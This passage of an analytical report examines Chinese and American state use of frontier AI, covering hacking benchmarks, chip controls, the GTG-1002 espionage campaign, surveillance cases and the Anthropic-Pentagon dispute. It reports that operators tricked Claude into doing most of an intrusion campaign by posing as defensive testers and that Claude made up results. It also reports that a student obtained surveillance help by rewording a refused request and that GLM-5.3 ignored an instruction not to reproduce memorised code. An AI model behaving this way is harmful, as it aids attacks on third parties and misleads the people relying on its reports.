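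Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai that wants tighter limits on Chinese AI, but other testers support parts of their account. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. In tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after researchers had forbidden it to, so a test that counts only correct answers may overrate the model.

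The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party used these findings in a report on Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, their chairmen write that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, attributing it to an unnamed American developer. In that comparison, a Chinese model released in August roughly matched an American one announced in April, which is still a lag of more than four months. The chairmen also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, for GLM-5.3's rank among open models, but in that passage they leave out the institute's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American leaders.

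The committees' claim that the gap in hacking has fallen below six months holds if CAISI's figure is correct, but not if Barry's is. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made what AISI considers some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Barry's figure therefore implies that GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with those jumps. Anthropic's tests suggest that it had, at least in turning software flaws into attacks, since Opus 4.6, the February model, failed all 100 tasks. Both results could be true, because a model can be far ahead in one part of hacking and ordinary in the rest.

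Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of its simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude. This difference matters greatly for criminals but much less for a government, which can remove the safeguards itself. The committees estimate that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing time.

### Chips, smuggling and rented computing

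Chinese companies stay close to the frontier with much less compute than their American rivals. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (18 November 2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to model weights. Congress set up the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, so it is more likely to stress China's ambition than the setbacks.

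Chinese companies have also obtained American chips. Some bought them legally, including the H800s that DeepSeek used, though the US government has changed which chips it allows. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Other companies relied on smugglers. CNAS, Remler's think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because so little is known about the smuggling. Prosecutors can prove much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

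Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Engineers in Beijing, for example, can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. This was largely legal because export controls traditionally cover goods that cross a border, and renting moves no chips across one. The Commerce Department's November rule covers such rentals, but enforcing it will be harder than inspecting shipments, because the data centre has to know who its real customer is, and that customer can sign the contract through a shell company in a third country.

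KrASIA reports that Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, credited GLM-5.3's gains to further training on the same base model. Such training usually takes far less compute than building a new base model. If Tang is right, more compute would not necessarily have produced a better GLM-5.3, and chip controls do little to stop a company from making an existing model much better at one dangerous task.

Export controls limit how widely a state can use a model more than they limit how capable the model is. An estimate of the gap in months compares one copy of a Chinese model with one copy of an American model, but a police force that wants to read a whole country's messages needs thousands of copies running day and night. The price of running each copy also matters. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.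 DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the weakest of the three, but a government might well prefer it for simple work in bulk.

### What copying contributes

American officials believe Chinese developers make up for scarce chips partly by copying. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in a September 2026 advisory on distillation that this copying was systematic. A company needs a model's answers to huge numbers of questions to distil it. The House committees say federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where the questions come from. The committees add that American companies supply some of the training data themselves, which is ordinary commerce.

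Beijing rejects the accusation and makes the same one against American companies. The security company Graphistry claimed that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when reporters asked about the claim, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry inferred this from outside the company, and models can resemble each other for innocent reasons, such as training on web pages that contain another model's answers.

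The accusations, even if all true, don't show how much the copying helped. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without it, which suggests that copying roughly halves the gap, but that figure includes legal imitation as well as distillation. A company that relies mainly on distillation, learning from its rival's answers, can get very close to the rival but will struggle to pass it.

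### Whether a small lead could become decisive

The argument that a lead of a few months matters depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose AI systems become good enough to do most of the work of building their successors, and progress then runs k times as fast as before. If the rival reaches this point g months after the leader, the leader will by then have made progress that would have taken k × g months at the old speed.

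If the leader had a six-month lead and its research began to run three times as fast, it would be 18 months of ordinary progress ahead when its rival reached the point where the speedup began. If research ran ten times as fast, it would be five years ahead. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive strategic advantage, the Gulf War, involved a lead of 20 to 30 years. Research would have to run 40 times as fast to gain even 20 years in six months. With the two-year lead he wanted, a tenfold speedup would be enough.

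The arithmetic makes assumptions that favour the leader. Even with better AI research, the leader would still have to test and build new weapons. Experiments need chips, so a laboratory with a thousand automated researchers may spend most of its time waiting for compute. The rival might also steal the automated researcher, which would end the lead at once. However, a leader that used its best system only inside the company would prevent its rival from distilling it, and chip controls would hurt the rival more if research depended on running huge numbers of AI workers.

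Nobody has measured k for a fully automated laboratory, because none exists. Even a small probability of a value like 40 would be worth taking seriously, since the loser might never get a second chance, but it is weak grounds for confidence that a six-month lead would be decisive. The leader's government would also have to recognise its advantage, prepare an operation that could survive nuclear retaliation, and decide to carry it out before the rival caught up.

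### How long armies take to absorb a model

Armed forces have seldom been able to use a new technology that quickly. Britain first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. More than 20 years later, in May 1940, France and Britain together had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some of theirs had thicker armour, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. Germany used its tanks better than Britain and France did, having grouped them into divisions, put radios in them and trained their crews to work with aircraft.

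AI will probably follow this pattern where it has to fit into an existing army. Suppose one army takes four years to build a new model into its command systems and another takes six. That two-year difference far outweighs a six-month gap between their models, and by then both armies will have replaced the original model several times. On this view, American officials should worry less about which country has the best model and more about which army learns to use AI faster. By the same reasoning, the PLA's old software and distrustful commanders should reassure Taiwan more than any benchmark result.

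The argument is much weaker for hacking and propaganda. A few dozen hacking specialists or an office that drafts propaganda can start using a new model the day it comes out, without new vehicles, training grounds or doctrine. If AI became able to redesign an army's software and train its staff, the delay would shrink, although generals would still have to trust the result.

### When six months matters

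As Remler argues, a model can do harm once it crosses an absolute capability threshold, whichever country is ahead. This may have happened in South Korea in the autumn of 2026, when someone broke into several of the country's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were well below the frontier in hacking, but this one was evidently capable enough for the break-ins.

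Thresholds and leads are connected, however, because a longer lead gives defenders more warning. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "a preparation time". Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws.

How much six months of warning is worth depends on how fast owners install repairs. Suppose half of the remaining owners install a repair in every period of h months. After a lead of g months, the share still exposed is 2^(−g/h). The repair speeds below are invented for illustration:

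| Target | Time for half to install the repair | Exposed after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 2 weeks | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Hospital software | 3 months | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| Power-plant controllers | 2 years | 89% | 84% | 71% |

A lead of a few months is enough to protect browsers, and a longer one adds almost nothing. Hospitals gain the most from a longer lead. Power plants remain exposed whether the lead is four months or twelve, so their owners would gain more from faster repairs than from another round of chip controls.

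Police in China might want to search a journalist's messages for criticism of the party. Existing models can tell a complaint from a joke in ordinary Chinese well enough for this, so the six months that protected nearly every browser would not help the journalist.

Even for browsers, the calculation depends on whoever finds a flaw reporting it. If the NSA finds one with an American model and keeps it for its own operations, nobody writes a patch and the lead doesn't protect users. China's rule on reporting software flaws gives its government the same temptation to keep them for its own use.

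The American lead puts Chinese defenders at a disadvantage because they face each new capability before they have a comparable model of their own. They benefit from the lead only when an American company's discovery of a flaw leads to a fix in software that both countries use. A Chinese hospital running such software is safer if the company reports the flaw, but the hospital can't know whether the company has done so until the update arrives.

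## What is known of Chinese state use of frontier AI

Test scores help to show what a Chinese agency could do with a model, but not what any agency has done. Most of the public evidence of actual use comes from American AI companies, which can read what their users type. The rest comes from Chinese rules, purchasing records and leaks. The strength of each case depends on who reported it, what they saw, how they decided who was responsible, and whether anyone else could check. The judgement of who was responsible, called attribution, is the weakest part of many of these cases and usually comes with a stated degree of confidence.

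### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation that the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins and gave no exact number. Some press accounts confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

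Human operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, so each task looked innocent by itself. Anthropic estimated from the number and pace of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

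That share leaves out building the system, which people did. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the most difficult step. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without it. Claude also made up results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check all its results. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

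GTG-1002 is the best-known case of a state apparently using AI to hack, but it is poor evidence about the danger of Chinese models because the campaign used an American one. It therefore can't support Remler's claim that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure".

### Why Anthropic blamed China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons but said he could not disclose everything. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that the Ministry of State Security would want. The group also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work on a Chinese holiday.

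The hackers' office hours are weak evidence, since anyone can keep or fake them. Their choice of targets is weak evidence too, since other governments would like to read the mail of technology companies and foreign ministries. Anthropic didn't publish its evidence of overlap with earlier hackers, which could be much stronger because groups often reuse servers and other investigators have tracked them for years.

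Investigators who expose a break-in normally publish "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that a second victim who finds the same traces can conclude that the same group broke in. It cites, as an example of good practice, a warning about Chinese state hacking that the US cybersecurity agency had recently issued with foreign partners.

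Anthropic's public report contained no such traces, which annoyed security specialists. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, found nothing in it that defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts also doubted the claims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but complained that nobody could tell which tasks AI had really sped up. Klein replied that the company had shared its indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Some outsiders could therefore check the attribution, but the public can't know whether they agreed.

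The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charge, saying that Anthropic had made it without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since Anthropic published little evidence. The claim that the government opposes hacking is much harder to believe, because several governments have released technical findings about Chinese state hacking.

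Anthropic has a commercial interest in fear of Chinese hackers. But it also had to admit that people had fooled Claude for long enough to steal from other organisations, and it is unlikely to have invented something so embarrassing. Someone very likely used Claude to break into several organisations. Chinese state sponsorship is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is Anthropic's own claim.

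Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also questioned why Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could build a private one, and she suspected that they wanted Washington to notice. Anthropic's later cases suggest that Chinese users probably chose Claude because it was good. Over the following year, people who appear to work for Chinese police and security offices used it for routine paperwork such as formatting daily briefings, which would be an unlikely way to send a geopolitical message.

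### Surveillance with an American model

Those later cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Eight of them concern China and bear on espionage, surveillance or weapons:

| Case | What the users did with Claude | Anthropic's view of the link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-14010 | Tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) |
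| GTG-14020 | Compiled files on religious leaders and members of the diaspora | Aligned with the government; one user claimed to be an information security officer for the state |
| GTG-14021 | Watched petitioners at home and dissidents abroad | A city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| GTG-14022 | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents and foreign news | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
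| GTG-10007 | Hacked organisations and searched for software flaws | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students; no agency named |
| GTG-17001 | Drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer; no firm named |
| GTG-17002 | Built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | A researcher with links to the PLA Academy of Military Sciences, among others |
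| GTG-17003 | Wrote briefings on foreign microwave weapons | A self-described defence intelligence writer |

The surveillance cases fit the definition of state misuse most clearly, if the attributions are right. In GTG-14021, the state security bureau produced daily reports on activists abroad and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual to teach colleagues how to use AI for this work. The police academy student used Claude to help single out ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which can mean intercepting someone on the way to file a complaint. Claude refused at first but complied after the student reworded the request.

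In GTG-14010, a user who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to seek informants close to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude worked through messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and helped to identify people who were short of money or had relatives still in Xinjiang. It then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It declined some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Recruiting informants is ordinary espionage, but threatening a man's family to make him talk would be repression wherever he lives. Anthropic does not report any such threat.

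These cases give some support to the prediction that AI will replace the people repression depends on. In GTG-14020, one operator apparently ran four streams of files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong followers. The files had a heading for leverage, meaning facts officials could use against the person. Anthropic claims that the unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The case study gives no staffing figures to support this, but it describes one person doing work that would normally take a team.

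Anthropic could see what was done much more clearly than who was behind it. It could read the requests, many of which contained official templates and jargon. A user's description of his own job is weaker evidence, because a contractor may exaggerate his connections and a student may be doing an exercise. Anthropic states lower confidence where it has less evidence. In the same report, it cites matching work by Microsoft for a Russian case and an investigation by journalists for a commercial spyware case, but it cites no such independent match for the four Chinese surveillance cases.

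China is one of several states in this record. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports on people linked to the governments of China, Mali and Iran. The Malian case was arguably larger than any Chinese one, since it involved a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. None of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes came from China, but Anthropic may have missed Chinese operations or chosen not to publish them.

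### Hacking and weapons work on Claude

GTG-10007 shows that state and private hackers can be hard to tell apart. The group, which probably worked from Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and searched security products for unknown flaws. CyberScoop called it "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". One member had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking.

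Anthropic calls this espionage, but the case doesn't establish state misuse, because Anthropic names no agency that gave the students orders. Thirteen automated agents did collect foreign military documents and news of the kind that Chinese intelligence would want. But Anthropic writes that all the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China, which would be an odd assignment for a foreign intelligence unit. The students may have worked for the state, hoped to sell to it, or been practising for a career.

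The three weapons cases have a stronger military connection but are mostly not misuse. Designing defences against torpedoes is ordinary work for a navy. The GTG-17002 software is more worrying because its author changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and air bases. But the software only models an attack, and armed forces everywhere plan for wars they may never fight.

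The same researcher connected the software to another model that he ran on an internal network. Anthropic could ban him from Claude, but it could not see what he did with the other model. All the evidence from American companies has this serious gap, because Chinese agencies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer keeps a record. Chinese developers have also published no comparable reports on officials who use their services. The public therefore knows most about Chinese officials who used American models, whose developers are more likely to report them.

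According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude while letting them think that Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. Anthropic judges that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the PLA, and describes that customer's activity as surveillance. If so, someone in or near the Chinese military chose a Chinese model but unknowingly used an American one, which left a record of the activity with Anthropic.

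### What OpenAI and Microsoft reported

OpenAI had published similar cases before GTG-1002. According to the Washington Examiner, it disclosed in February 2025 that a China-linked group was building a tool to monitor social media in Western countries and send reports to Chinese security services. The group used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material. OpenAI thought the tool itself ran on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which had no way to switch it off.

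In October 2025 OpenAI described users with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The proposal isn't evidence that anyone built the system, but any use of it would be repressive because it would treat people as suspects on the basis of their ethnicity.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported the case with the best outside support. It said a user connected to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about campaigns against the government's critics abroad. One report described an effort to spread false news of a dissident's death, and similar rumours had circulated online in 2023. The user was therefore probably describing real operations, but the rumours don't show how much AI contributed, because the operators may have spread them without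 ChatGPT's help.

Microsoft reported in October 2025 that hackers in China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were using AI to automate phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and to create fake content. The Washington Examiner calls the hackers state-sponsored in one sentence and cybercriminals in the next. These are different accusations, and a hacker's country does not show whether the state sponsored them.

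### Censorship and policing inside China

The evidence on censorship is better because much of it is official and anyone with an account can test the rest. The state publishes the rules that require models to support the party's values. Remler points out that its 2025 framework for AI safety lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks that developers should control.

For "The Party's AI" (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that has taken money from the Australian and American governments, tested several Chinese models with politically sensitive pictures. It found that censorship extended to images as well as text. Other researchers can repeat such a test, so ASPI's funding matters less here than it would for a claim based on secret sources. If a model won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, that doesn't show whether the developer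 removed the subject in training or added a filter afterwards, but either method keeps the information from the user.

ASPI also examined AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean that could help officials monitor what minorities say. This part relies more on public documents and companies' own claims. Suppliers have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well their systems predict unrest, and the police chiefs who buy them have little incentive to report that they don't work.

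In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch reported that a researcher had found an unprotected database on a server belonging to Baidu, a Chinese internet company. It contained 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The material referred to "public opinion work", a Communist Party term for controlling what people read and say. The leak gave outsiders a rare view of a working system, or at least one under construction. Because they could examine the data, it is unusually good evidence of the system's purpose, but they could not establish who had built it.

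The best-documented Chinese police surveillance predates these models. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to send information to a central database. The app directed officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity. It mostly matched records, which requires far less than a frontier system. This history makes it plausible that Chinese police would use better models for repression. But a report of "AI surveillance" in China may refer to a camera, a database or a language model, and only the last is evidence about frontier AI.

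### What military purchasing records can show

The PLA publishes requests for proposals for some of what it wants to buy. "China's Military AI Wish List" (February 2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers thousands of these requests from January 2023 to December 2024. Three CSET staff members also discussed the PLA's plans in a Foreign Affairs article, listed with the study under CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

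These requests are good evidence because the PLA wrote them for its suppliers rather than for foreign readers, and other researchers can check the same notices while they remain online. They show what officers wanted, but not whether the PLA got it. A unit might ask for software that identifies warships in satellite images and receive something that mistakes fishing boats for destroyers, or it might cancel the purchase. The most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public notices, so counting requests could make the PLA look more interested in mundane software than it is.

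CSET's study of new PLA suppliers used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay. But it doesn't show that the supplier delivered the product, that soldiers learned to use it, or that a commander trusted it during an exercise.

Both samples also end by 31 December 2024, about three weeks before DeepSeek released R1. They can show that the PLA wanted AI before cheap and capable Chinese reasoning models existed, but not what it did once it could download one.

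### DeepSeek, Zhipu and the PLA

Later tenders partly fill that gap. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, though that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

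This evidence supports the claim that Chinese military organisations want DeepSeek and have begun to build it into products, but it doesn't show DeepSeek's staff working for the PLA. In June 2025 an American official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The official also said that the purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify that count. Such mentions would be much better evidence of military use than of willing help from the company.

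There is less evidence on police use, and most of it comes from announcements by police forces and their suppliers. The announcement of a purchase would look the same whether officers used DeepSeek to summarise burglary reports or to sort petitioners by how much trouble they might cause.

American officials blacklisted Zhipu (Z.ai), saying that it was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. A later report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party includes an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". The Cyberspace Force is the PLA branch responsible for computer network operations, so a working relationship with it would matter far more than ordinary sales to state-owned companies.

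The annex fills less than a page, and another annex is classified. A blacklisting records what officials concluded, but outsiders can't see the evidence to test it. Even a documented contract between Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force would not show whether the force used GLM to attack anyone or to defend its own networks. American AI companies also work with military cyber units, and a contract alone would not prove misuse by either country.

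### The South Korean bank breaches

In autumn 2026, hackers broke into at least seven financial firms in South Korea and exposed the details of more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included incomes and loan limits. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in computer networks, but those traces alone do not show that the Chinese state was involved.

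Nobody had identified the hackers who targeted South Korea's biggest banks, or a state behind them, according to NDTV Profit's *Hackers Turn To Chinese AI Agent To Target South Korea's Biggest Banks*. A South Korean official thought it "highly likely" that the attackers had used ARTEX, a Chinese AI agent, but Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* notes that this would not establish who they were. ARTEX is open-source, so people anywhere can download it. It also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

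The security company CrowdStrike published a fuller analysis on 7 October. It found that the attacker had mainly run ARTEX on a DeepSeek model and had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). 72news.ru, a Russian site citing Yonhap, adds that the attacker had asked where to sell stolen Korean data and that CrowdStrike had not tied the activity to any known group.

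The use of a DeepSeek model does not prove that Beijing ordered the attack. Grok and Claude Code are American products, so the same reasoning would make the use of Grok proof that Washington ordered it, and would make GTG-1002 an American operation because it used Claude.

The language of the prompts is better evidence than the origin of the tools, but it points to a person rather than a government. In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong province in southern China. The attacker had earlier entered a date of birth that would have made this person 19. The details could be a careless criminal's own, or a false trail. Police had found 28 internet addresses by 8 October and thought most of them hid the real source.

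An attacker who wants money could still work for a state, since North Korean government hackers steal from banks to raise revenue. But nothing public by that date showed that Chinese officials had ordered or hired the attacker, and unless they had, the breaches were a crime and not state misuse. The House committees call South Korea "an early warning". That is fair as a warning about cheap hacking tools that anyone can use, wherever this attacker lives.

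Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* mentions that, a few months after GTG-1002, a security firm accused China-linked hackers of carrying out the first fully autonomous cyberattacks in Taiwan. China has an obvious motive to hack Taiwan, but this claim deserves similar caution because "China-linked" could describe an officer, a contractor or a patriotic volunteer.

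### What nobody has shown in public

No public evidence has yet established that a state-ordered attack ran on a Chinese frontier model. In the hacking cases documented in detail, the attackers used Claude, and the Korean case, which involved Chinese models, has no known link to a state. Nor has anyone publicly shown that the PLA used a language model to choose targets in combat, or that China's top leaders personally ordered any of the operations that American companies exposed. Chinese secrecy would hide much of this if it had happened, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

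The most serious gap in what is known concerns biological weapons. US administrations have long questioned whether China fully complies with the treaty that bans them, and China insists that it does. No public report shows the Chinese state using frontier AI to develop these weapons.

The closest evidence comes from five cases Anthropic described, in which researchers used Claude for work on viruses, venoms and toxins. One involved a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application appeared to come from civilian scientists but placed the work at a military institute. Research like this can lead to vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Anthropic found about 35 research projects in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, and most were ordinary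 civilian science.

Anthropic did not name the countries involved. It says some of the work took place where it offers no service, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the available information does not establish that the military institute is Chinese. Anthropic says it kept the names secret because publishing them could put the scientists in danger, but this also prevents outsiders from finding out which governments paid for the research.

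## What is known of American state use of frontier AI

In most American cases, the user is known because officials acknowledge in contracts and court filings that their agencies use frontier models, but hardly anyone outside the government has seen what the models did. In the Chinese cases, Anthropic could often read what a user asked Claude to do but had to infer whom the user worked for.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

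On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy for the American armed forces. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced seven leading projects in its *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. They include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help manage a battle, faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to advanced generative models. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) also orders each military department and combatant command to pick at least three more projects within 30 days, and mentions others in a classified annex.

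The memorandum is public and states what Hegseth wants, but like the PLA's purchasing notices, it doesn't show what soldiers received. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that it is the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. That suggests American forces also find AI easier to order than to absorb. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) quotes the memorandum's call for "America's Military AI Dominance", a phrase whose Chinese equivalent would alarm American officials if it appeared in a PLA document.

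One instruction soon caused trouble. Hegseth told officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

### Claude in military operations

There is strong public evidence that American forces have used a frontier model in military operations. In an April 2026 order, a federal appeals court wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 in connection with "various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

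Much less is known about what Claude did in those operations. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support the bombing. A model could support bombing by ranking targets, summarising intercepted messages or scheduling fuel deliveries. Remler repeats the claim that Claude helped choose targets. The claim is plausible, but outsiders have no logs to check it against.

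They also can't check how carefully officers reviewed the model's suggestions. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour makes the final decision on each, but spends an average of only 36 seconds on it.

The evidence on Venezuela is weaker. A Romanian newspaper article, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Many international lawyers thought the raid breached the UN Charter, while Washington described it as the arrest of an indicted drug trafficker. If the lawyers are right and Claude helped plan the raid, that was state misuse by the same test that would apply to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The same test applies to any use of Claude in the war with Iran.

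### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case in either country of a developer refusing its government. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes the two sides' emails and sets out the undisputed facts.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

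In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

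The disagreement was therefore about the word "lawful". American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. Agencies can also legally buy large amounts of data about Americans and search it with AI. A promise to obey the law would have allowed much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

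Hegseth replied that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, and that no company should have a veto. This is a serious argument, since a commander can't easily plan around a supplier who may object. His demand doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning either of the banned uses.

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov were weaker than one might assume from the argument over them, because they existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model or shut it down, so it would probably have learned of a violation only through a leak.

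### The government's measures against the company

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits, although the supply-chain label implied that Claude was too dangerous to use.

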